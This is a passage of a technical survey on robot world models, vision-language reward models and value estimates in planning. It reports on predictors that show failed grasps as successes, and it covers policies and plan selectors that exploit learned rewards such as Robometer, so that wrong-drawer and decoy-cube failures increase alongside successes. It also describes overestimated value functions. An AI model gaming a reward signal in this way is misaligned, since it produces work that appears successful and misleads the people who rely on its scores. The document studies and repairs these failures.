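Recording two actions with different outcomes in the same scene changes this. A predictor that ignores actions has to give both the same chance of success, $p$. With the usual logarithmic loss, its total error on the pair is

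$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p) \ge 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39,$$

and the minimum is at $p = 1/2$. A predictor that uses the actions can bring the error on the pair close to zero.

The proof shows that a model can fit the data while ignoring actions, but a real network might still learn the effects of actions from similar scenes. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested released models. One was a version of Cosmos Policy for a two-armed robot called ALOHA, which predicts future images and how likely the task is to succeed. They took the actions from 40 recorded episodes and froze them, reversed their order, or opened both grippers. The predicted success values changed by less than 0.01. They didn't execute the altered actions, so the test doesn't show how many of these predictions were wrong, but a robot that opens both grippers should usually be less likely to succeed.

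When a model predicts the same outcome for every candidate plan, the planner chooses among them by the remaining terms of the score. In the example of the robot carrying a cup, each step with the motors running subtracts half a point. Suppose one plan uses two steps to tighten the grip, and another skips them and drops the cup on the way. If the model does not account for the grip, it predicts a delivered cup for both plans, and the planner picks the one that drops the cup because it scores one point higher.

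### Missed grasps that become successes

MiraBench measures how often world models predict success for actions that fail. Yang and colleagues start from actions that complete a task and spoil them in one of six ways: too little grip force, letting go too early, slipping while carrying, shaking on contact, tilting the wrist, or overshooting the object. For models that take written instructions instead of motor commands, they describe the failure in words. An automated judge then checks whether the predicted video still shows success, and *optimism bias* is the share of failing actions whose videos it marks as successful. The judge agreed with human experts on more than 85% of test samples.

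Across 12 models and model versions, the videos preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of failures. Further training on successful demonstrations reduced this share from 48.7% to 23.1% for the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model. The same training raised the share of its videos that completed the task when the actions were good from 14% to 92%. The larger version of DreamDojo did worse, preserving 12.8% of failures with or without this training.

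A high score on this test can be misleading. Wan 2.1, which scored 87.2%, completed only 58% of the tasks when given good instructions, and a model that rarely predicts success will also rarely predict it falsely. MiraBench also assumes that the altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues applied the same six alterations to a different set of simulated tasks and executed the altered sequences. Only 484 of 1,680 failed, and fewer than half failed even at the strongest setting. The tasks and the size of the alterations differ from MiraBench's, so these figures don't give its error rate, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic may be correct.

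*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) avoids this assumption by comparing predictions with recordings of real attempts. Its benchmark has 335 episodes of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts fail in the episodes with a human operator. A world model receives the first image and the complete list of recorded actions, and the benchmark compares the video it generates with what happened. In one example, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model shows it picking the fruit up.

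The seven models that Duan and colleagues tested could reproduce the arm's movement accurately and still get the object wrong, even though success in most tasks depends on the object. On one of the robots, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the position of the object, according to *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post based on a trade-press report. A likely reason is that the arm's path follows almost directly from the commands, whereas the object moves with the gripper only if the fingers have a firm hold.

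A false grasp also spoils later predictions, because the model continues from a scene in which the robot is holding the fruit. O'Shei reports that Cosmos 3's visual accuracy score fell from 54.0 over the first 30 seconds to 26.6 over whole episodes, while GE-Sim 2.0's fell only from 73.9 to 63.3.

Duan and colleagues also supply training data for one of the robots, and about 20% of the attempts in it fail or go badly. False successes persist, so including a modest share of failures in the data doesn't seem to be enough to prevent them.

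### Failure insensitivity

Xu and colleagues call a model *failure-insensitive* when its predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail from the same starting point. Optimism concerns only the failing actions. A model that predicts failure for every action isn't optimistic, but it is failure-insensitive, so a planner can't use it to rank plans.

They therefore test models on pairs of action sequences, one that succeeds and one that fails. For a model that predicts a success value $V$ between 0 and 1, the main measure is the average gap over $N$ pairs:

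$$\Delta_{SF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting situation, $a_i^+$ the successful sequence and $a_i^-$ the failing one. The researchers also report optimism, the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5, and false alarms, the share of successful sequences with a value of 0.5 or less. A further measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that the model gives a random success a higher value than a random failure, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

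Some models predict only video. For these, the researchers compare the last predicted image with photographs of the real success and the real failure:

$$s(a) = d(\hat{z}(a), z^-) - d(\hat{z}(a), z^+)$$

$\hat{z}(a)$ is the representation of the predicted image, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are those of the two photographs, and $d$ is the mean squared difference. A positive $s$ means that the predicted image looks more like the photograph of the success.

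By these measures, released models did badly. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Cosmos Policy gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.603 for successes and 0.601 for failures, and the AUROC was 0.497. The researchers also tested Ctrl-World, a video model, on a real robot arm after adapting it to their laboratory using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup, its prediction looked more like the success than the failure.

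### Training on executed failures

Xu and colleagues base their repair, *CureWM*, on the argument about pairs. They take a successful demonstration, leave its beginning unchanged, and corrupt the later actions in one of MiraBench's six ways at several strengths. Many altered sequences still succeed, so they execute each one to find out whether it fails. They then continue training the released model on its original data and the new recordings, including the successes. For LIBERO, they added 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 existing records. All the new recordings came from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three task sets test whether the repair carries over.

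In the table, each arrow goes from the control model's number to the repaired model's. The control model received the same amount of extra training, but only on the original data.

| Task set | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
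| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99% → 99% |

Low optimism can be misleading. On LIBERO-10, the model was rarely optimistic because it predicted failure for nearly every action sequence, and its values contained almost no information about which sequences would succeed.

The 30% for LIBERO-Goal is the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%. Most of the test demonstrations also appeared in the original training data in their unaltered form. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that were new to the models. On those, the control model's optimism was already lower, at 28%, and the repair reduced it to 11%.

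On the real robot, the number of failing sequences with a success-like prediction fell from 27 of 30 before the repair to 10 of 30 after it. People who watched some of the videos judged that 8 of 15 predictions showed success before the repair and none did afterwards, compared with 13 and 6 by the distance measure.

The kind of failure in the new data also mattered. In a shorter training run, Xu and colleagues compared 140 of their altered demonstrations with 140 failures the robot had produced itself, keeping the rest of the data the same. The gap between successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the robot's own failures. The robot's own failures lowered the values of successful actions too, which reduced optimism without improving the ranking much. This fits the argument about pairs, although the two sets also differed in how and when the attempts failed.

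Better predictions didn't clearly lead to better choices of action. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Xu and colleagues had the model choose among several sampled actions by predicted value and found no statistically reliable improvement. After one version of the repair, the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 trials, compared with 28 before, though longer training raised this to 26. Part of the reason is that Cosmos Policy also generates the robot's actions, so training on failed attempts taught it some bad ones. The driving study did find better choices, but its NAVSIM scenes always offered one good plan and one bad one, which gives a better prediction more chance to improve the choice.

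### Reward functions for predicted states

Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, proposes adapting the reward function to the world model's mistakes. Suppose that a robot executes actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ in a world without randomness and receives rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$ in the real states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ For the same actions, the world model predicts the states $\hat{s}_0, \hat{s}_1, \dots$ The planner applies its reward function $R$ to the predicted states, so the error in a plan's total score is at most

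$$\sum_t \gamma^t \,\lvert R(\hat{s}_t, a_t) - r_t \rvert.$$

A reward function that is perfect in reality satisfies $R(s_t, a_t) = r_t$, but this doesn't guarantee a suitable value for the predicted state $\hat{s}_t$. The sum contains only predicted states, some of which could never occur in reality. The score is accurate if $R$ gives each predicted state the reward that the robot actually receives at that step. Talvitie therefore argues for training $R$ on the model's own predictions. The robot executes some actions, the model predicts the states for the same actions, and each predicted state gets the real reward from that step as its label. In Talvitie's experiments, this could improve control dramatically when the world model was flawed.

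For the missed fruit, an ordinary reward function would give full reward to the predicted image of the fruit in the gripper. Talvitie's method would label that image with zero, because the real gripper was empty. If false grasps look slightly different from real ones, for example because the fruit floats between the fingers, the reward function can learn to recognize them. But if the model predicts the same image for a good grasp and a bad one, a reward function that receives only the image must rate both the same. If half of such grasps succeed, the best rating for each is 0.5, which removes the optimism on average but still scores the two plans equally.

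The training data also go out of date. Retraining the world model changes its predictions, and a planner using the new reward function will choose different plans, which lead to predicted states the reward function hasn't been trained on.

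## Reward models that score failures as progress

Even if a world model predicts every outcome correctly, the planner depends on its reward model to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A hand-written reward for opening a drawer needs a sensor that measures how far the drawer has moved. A visual reward model needs only camera images and a written instruction, so engineers can use the same model for many tasks.

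### How visual reward models learn

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built such a model from a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. RoboReward takes an instruction and a video of a complete attempt, and returns a progress score from 1 to 5. The researchers chose this scale after training simulated robots on several kinds of learned reward. A learned progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward and much better than a learned pass-or-fail judgement. A continuous score did as well as five levels, but people label five levels more consistently.

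Because robot recordings mostly show successes, Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from them. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot lifting a cup might become a failed attempt to lift a spoon. They also cut videos short so that the task was left unfinished.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained their model, *ROBOMETER*, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from human demonstrators. For each of eight frames from a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

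Progress labels are based on elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, so the middle of the video counts as half done. Failed attempts have no such label, and the model learns from them by being trained to rank the successful video above the failed one. Liang and colleagues also train on parts of videos played backwards, with falling progress labels, and on instructions paired with videos of other tasks, with progress set to zero. On recordings from laboratories that contributed no training data, they compared the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts with the true order. The agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

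Robometer was partly a response to a flaw in RoboReward, which counted some failures as successes. While a robot practised handling a bowl on a cluttered table, RoboReward reported 51 successes, 45 of them false, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer reported 18, all real. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no access to contact forces or grip firmness, and that they didn't train it to recognize dangerous states.

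### Planners and unfamiliar states

Training data constrain a network's output much less on unfamiliar inputs than on inputs similar to the data. A program that searches for the image a classifier rates as most dog-like usually finds a strange pattern of dog-like textures that looks nothing like a photograph. Similarly, a reward model probably gives very high scores to some states unlike anything in its training data.

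A robot that learns by trial and error has to carry out a behaviour before it can receive a reward for it. If people check some of its attempts, they can label the overrated ones as failures and retrain the reward model, which improves it on exactly the states the robot has started to reach. A planner can find an overrated state by searching the world model's predictions, before the robot moves and before anyone has had the chance to correct the reward model there. The first real attempt may then injure someone, for example by spilling boiling water on them, and correcting the reward model afterwards can only help prevent later injuries.

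This argument assumes that somebody does the checking. Trial and error has no such protection when the reward model never changes, and it also finds the model's flaws. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that robots trained on rewards from general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro quickly discovered behaviour that these models rated as successful but that didn't accomplish the task. Planners can limit the danger by considering only plans that resemble recorded behaviour. This helps them avoid unfamiliar states, but a reward model can also be wrong about ordinary ones.

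### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to follow the instruction "open the middle drawer" at a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

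The robot's controller was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise, in several steps, into a short sequence of actions. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then continued its training by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per run. In each run, the reward was either Robometer's success probability for the last frame or the true completion, which is how far the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 millimetres. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs.

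| Reward in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs with Robometer increased both outcomes. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the training worked.

The recipe in the third row comes from Liang and colleagues. It subtracts one point per time step, adds Robometer's progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment with the same drawers, Luo and colleagues found that the probability crossed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also crossed earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes, so the robot received a smaller time penalty for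 opening the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with true completion. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, though the increase with Robometer could be due to chance.

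### How an average hides the mistake

The usual test of a reward model is whether it scores successes above failures. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But AUROC compares successes with failures in pairs, and those pairs are of two kinds. Let $S$ stand for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures, $N$ for the other failures and $F$ for all failures. If $\lambda$ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures, then

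$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}.$$

The 512 attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$, the share of failures that involved the wrong object, is 72/424, or 0.17. Most of the other failures hardly moved the drawer, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. Its AUROC for wrong-object failures was 0.539, close to chance. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. It would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success.

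This qualifies a result from Lee and colleagues, who found on three simulated tasks that reward models with a lower average error on held-out recordings produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. An average error can hide a small group of failures, as AUROC can, and a robot's success rate doesn't measure what it does when it fails.

To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. So the score depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but a video of a different task usually differs in much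 more than the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the robot performing the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Why both outcomes grow

Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures on average, so it may seem odd that training increased both. The explanation comes from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the initial policy. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the execution $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be its score. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

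$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the executions that $\pi$ produces, and $\beta$ is the price of departing from the initial policy. Now define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into

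$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. It multiplies each execution's probability by its exponentiated score and rescales the results.

An outcome $c$, such as a wrong-object failure, therefore changes its share from $p_0(c)$ to

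$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{E_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{E_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the share of outcome $c$ is multiplied by about $1 + (E[r \mid c] - E[r])/\beta$. An outcome then becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average over all executions.

On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all executions 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If we assume for simplicity that every execution scored its outcome's average, and set $\beta = 0.5$, the formula raises the share of successes from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the share of other failures falls from 69% to 47%. The low scores of the many failed attempts that hardly move a drawer are enough to increase both of the other shares.

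Luo and colleagues observed this in five runs from a second initial policy, which earlier training had already exposed to both reward models. They compared the same test episodes before and after training. Of the attempts that had initially failed for reasons other than a wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

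The formula describes an ideal optimizer that only redistributes existing behaviour, whereas real training also creates new behaviour. For the first policy, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and eight runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ to match the increase in score from training, so the comparison tests how that increase divides between outcomes, not its overall size.

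As optimization gets stronger ($\beta$ shrinks), the highest-scoring executions dominate, whatever the average scores are. If most of these are wrong-object failures, they begin to replace successes and the success rate falls.

### Predictions on a stacking task

The comparison with all executions works for the drawers because opening the wrong drawer can replace any other behaviour. In the second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy chooses a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of those two stacks.

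With the two reddish cubes, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube came from what Luo and colleagues call the second position. When the decoy was there, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training with Robometer would produce more decoy stacks. It raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them.

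They also predicted no increase for two other arrangements, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero in both. In the first, they swapped the cubes so that the target had the favoured position. In the second, they moved the target back to its original position and used a decoy that was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, and because the policy has the same position preference with either decoy, the combined scores favoured the target.

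These results suggest a check that engineers can run before training. They run the initial policy once on the test scenes, label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the reward model. It is a warning sign if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they could replace. The check takes 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator to provide labels, a person can label the executions by watching the videos.

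The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and the engineer has to know what a failure replaces. In the stacking arrangement with the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 against 0.34 for all attempts, so the rule used for the drawer task would have raised a false alarm. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already makes sometimes.

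### Putting the other objects back

Gentler training doesn't solve the problem. In the runs from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because most wrong-object failures then ranked above successes.

The repair that worked changes the pictures that Robometer scores. After each simulated execution, Luo and colleagues restore the recorded state for each of the eight frames, move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and render the frames again. The pictures of an attempt that opened the upper drawer now show a robot arm beside an unchanged cabinet, and the attempt's average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Successful attempts still average 0.61.

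Training on the *re-rendered reward* raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69% wrong-object stacks, the re-rendered reward produced none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement comes from moving them back.

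A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawers. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced the successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering reduces safety because it also erases side effects from the pictures. In the example of the robot carrying a cup past a person, the instruction doesn't mention the person, so the new pictures would show them standing undisturbed even if the robot had knocked them over. Re-rendering removes the reward for moving the wrong object without adding a penalty for it.

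Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator. Using it as the reward for the second initial policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no further improvement. This classifier works for one task and needs labels, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

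### From fine-tuning to ranking plans

All these experiments fine-tune a policy, and none uses a world model. Robometer scored pictures of what the robot had done, whereas a planner would give it predicted pictures. Its confusion between drawers also applies to planning, because if a plan opens the wrong drawer, even a perfect prediction shows that drawer opening. A good AUROC can still hide this confusion. The exponential formula applies to planning in part. MPPI weights its sampled plans in the same way, with the temperature as $\beta$, but then averages their actions. A planner that takes the highest score corresponds to the limit where $\beta$ goes to zero, so it starts in the regime where the top scores determine the result.

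The closest experiment to planning leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and trains only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences at the start of an attempt. Each sequence produces different behavior, so the selector is choosing among 24 candidates by score. In two drawer runs, the average Robometer score rose from about 0.3 to 0.8. Successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on true completion reached 54 and 58 successes with the same 24 sequences, which shows that good candidates were available and that selecting by Robometer score led away from them.

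The problem depends on the combination of task and reward model. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 selector runs across both tasks, using Robometer or LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text. The 11 included all five drawer runs with Robometer and none of the six with LIV. The formula predicted the changes in wrong-object failures well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes over 26 comparisons. But the selector learns each sequence's average score from many real attempts, while a planner usually scores a candidate once, on predicted frames. The planner's scores are therefore also affected by the world model's errors and more likely to be high by chance.

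A planner acts on the highest score, so the average scores in the check can be misleading. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 drawer attempts from the second initial policy and from policies trained from it, some with Robometer as the reward. Successes outnumbered wrong-object failures by 6,340 to 3,636, but 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer. A version of the check for planners would have to compare the highest scores for each outcome.

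The re-rendering repair is harder to transfer to world models that predict images or latent states, because it needs a simulator that stores the position of every object, and these models have no explicit list of positions to reset.

In one small planning experiment, Robometer helped a robot choose the right object. Liang and colleagues combined it with DreamZero, a world model that generates future images and the actions leading to them. The robot had to put a toy ice cream on a pink plate among plates of other colours, and DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate. When Robometer ranked six candidates at each step, the success rate over ten trials rose from 20% to 70%. Robometer may distinguish plates by colour more easily than drawers by position, as it did with the blue cube, and with only six candidates the search had little chance of finding an overrated plan.

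## Value estimates at the end of the planning horizon

A planner in the TD-MPC family can misrank plans even with a sound reward model, because the value estimate it adds for the last predicted state may be wrong. This estimate replaces a longer search, which would need more samples because longer plans can vary in more ways.

*Soft MPCritic* (2026) describes the value function as a way of caching long-horizon planning, where training works out distant consequences in advance so that a short search can use the result. *TACTIC* (2026) reports that its planner for robot arms that touch their surroundings along their whole length succeeded in 6 of 10 maze trials with a value term and 2 of 10 without it.

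### A five-step example

Suppose that a humanoid robot earns up to 1 point per step for walking at the right speed. The horizon is five steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Plan A walks the whole time and earns 1 point per step. Plan B stands still for four steps, leans forward on the fifth, and earns nothing. From either final pose, the robot would really go on to earn 80 points, but the value function overrates the leaning pose by 7%, at 85.6 points. The scores are

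$$\phi_A = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 + 0.99^5 \times 80 = 4.90 + 76.08 = 80.98,$$

$$\phi_B = 0 + 0.99^5 \times 85.6 = 81.40.$$

The planner picks B, which is really worth 4.9 points less. Here a 7% error outweighs the largest possible difference in predicted rewards. Most candidates differ by much less. If A earned 0.9 points per step and B earned 0.8, an overestimate of 0.52 points, or less than 1%, would reverse the ranking.

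The value term has this much influence because it covers much more time than the planned steps do. If a robot earns the same reward at every step forever, the value term makes up a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the plan's score, where H is the number of steps in the horizon. With γ = 0.99, that is 97% for a horizon of three steps, 95% for five and 86% for fifteen.

Replanning may not help. The robot executes only the first step of plan B, which is to stand still, and then plans again. The leaning pose is still reachable in five steps and still overrated, so the planner can make the same choice. The robot could stand still indefinitely and never reach the pose that would reveal the mistake.

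### Why training leaves the error in place

Visiting an overrated state normally corrects its value, because the robot finds out what it really earns there. In TD-MPC2, the training method weakens this correction. Alongside the world model, the system trains a *policy network*, which chooses an action for a given state without any search. The policy supplies some of the planner's candidates, and it also helps to train the value function. For each executed step, the training target for the value function $Q$ is

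$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot received, $s'$ is the state it reached, and $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would choose there. But the robot follows the planner, which may choose a very different action in $s'$. The recordings then contain no result for the policy's action, and $Q$ must extrapolate its value from other actions. Training also pushes the policy towards actions with a high $Q$, which favours actions whose value $Q$ overestimates.

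These errors add up from step to step. If the policy's next action is overrated by an extra 0.1 points in every state, the total error $e$ satisfies $e = \gamma(e + 0.1)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it grows to 9.9 points. TD-MPC2 tries to counteract this by using the lower estimate from two randomly chosen value networks in each target, but this can't remove an overestimate that both networks share.

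*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) uses the term *actor divergence* for the mismatch between the planner that collects the data and the policy that trains the value function. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate its effect with a world of six states, two of them final. The value function is wrong about the final states. When the planner starts on the left, it looks one step ahead, finds the best route and earns 10 points, so it never visits the other final state and the error remains. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse final state. An agent that went wherever the estimate was highest would have visited the overrated state immediately and corrected the estimate.

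### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

Lin and colleagues measured the error on four simulated tasks. They compared the value estimate at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. They chose starting states because errors from later states accumulate there.

| Task | Motor commands per step | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
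| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, crossing slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The percentages depend on how well the policy performs by itself, and it performs badly on the hardest tasks. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) trained TD-MPC2 on the same running task and recorded an average return of 136 with the planner and 8 with the policy alone. Because a robot that keeps planning gets a much higher return, the value function's error in predicting that robot's return is smaller than 2,159% suggests.

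The overestimate was larger on the tasks with more motor commands, though the tasks also differ in other ways. A likely reason is that more commands give the policy more ways to exploit the value function. If a small change to each command wrongly raises the estimate a little, a policy with 61 commands can combine 61 of these errors. The recordings also cover a smaller part of the possible actions when there are more commands. If the policy and the planner differ by 0.1 in every command, the Euclidean distance between their actions is 0.2 with four commands and 0.78 with 61.

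### Separating model error from value error

Lin and colleagues adapt a theorem from the 2020 paper to show how the different errors affect a planner. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the world model's largest error in predicting the next state, $\varepsilon_p$ the loss from not finding the plan with the best score, and $\varepsilon_v$ the largest difference between the value function and the policy's real value. After long training, the planner's return falls short of the best possible return by at most

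$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C(\varepsilon_m) + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_v\right].$$

$C$ depends on the world model's error but not on the value function's. A better world model therefore reduces the first term and leaves the last one unchanged.

The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee. With TD-MPC2's horizon of three steps, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a loss of about 1.3 million points for a value error of one point, although the largest possible loss is 100. The formula is more informative about the effect of the horizon, since the factor that multiplies the value error, $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma^H)$, falls from 99 for one step to 33 for three and 6 for fifteen.

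If the value function can reach its maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the terms in $C$ combine so that model error adds $2\gamma\varepsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound on the loss, whatever the horizon. This is because the worst case assumes that a wrong prediction ruins the estimate of all later rewards, whether the planner counts them one by one or through the value function. In practice, however, Spieler and Behnke found that a longer horizon lowered returns on some tasks, possibly because the world model had trained only on shorter rollouts.

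The length of the horizon also affects how the value error grows during training. On the running task, Lin and colleagues found that the error grew almost linearly over two million training steps with a horizon of one step. With a horizon of three steps, it grew faster at first but then slowed.

They also argue that value errors widen the gap between the policy and the planner, and that the wider gap produces more value errors. Their theorems are consistent with this loop but don't prove it. One gives only an upper limit on the gap in returns, and they describe that limit as quite loose. Another proves that policies with different returns must differ somewhere in their action probabilities, but for a 50-point gap in returns it guarantees a difference of only 0.25 percentage points. The better evidence comes from changing the training method.

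### Keeping the policy close to the planner

Lin and colleagues change how the policy is trained and leave the planner alone. In each recorded state, training now maximizes the average of

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \ln \mu(a \mid s)$$

over the policy's actions. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. The new third term uses $\mu$, the distribution of actions that the planner arrived at when it visited the state. It penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take, so the value function gets fewer questions about actions missing from the recordings. The term switches on only after the value estimates pass a threshold, which leaves the policy free to explore at the beginning.

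The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return at the end of training on 14 humanoid tasks with 61 motor commands. On seven tasks from an older benchmark, the improvement was small on average. Three dog tasks improved clearly, while humanoids with 21 motor commands did about as well as before.

In a further test on two tasks, Lin and colleagues removed the value term and trained the policy only to imitate the planner. The policy performed almost as well, which suggests that most of the gain came from keeping its actions close to the recorded ones.

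The 2020 paper instead restricts the planner to actions similar to the policy's. Lin and colleagues argue that this limits how freely the planner can explore to find better actions.

A policy that imitates old recordings learns the choices of an older, worse planner. To avoid this, the system BMPC plans again from recorded states and trains the policy on the new plans. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that the robot never executes these new plans, so if a plan scores well only because of an error, no new data will correct the error. They therefore penalize uncertain estimates when making the new plans, which helped on tasks where an episode can end early but not on others.

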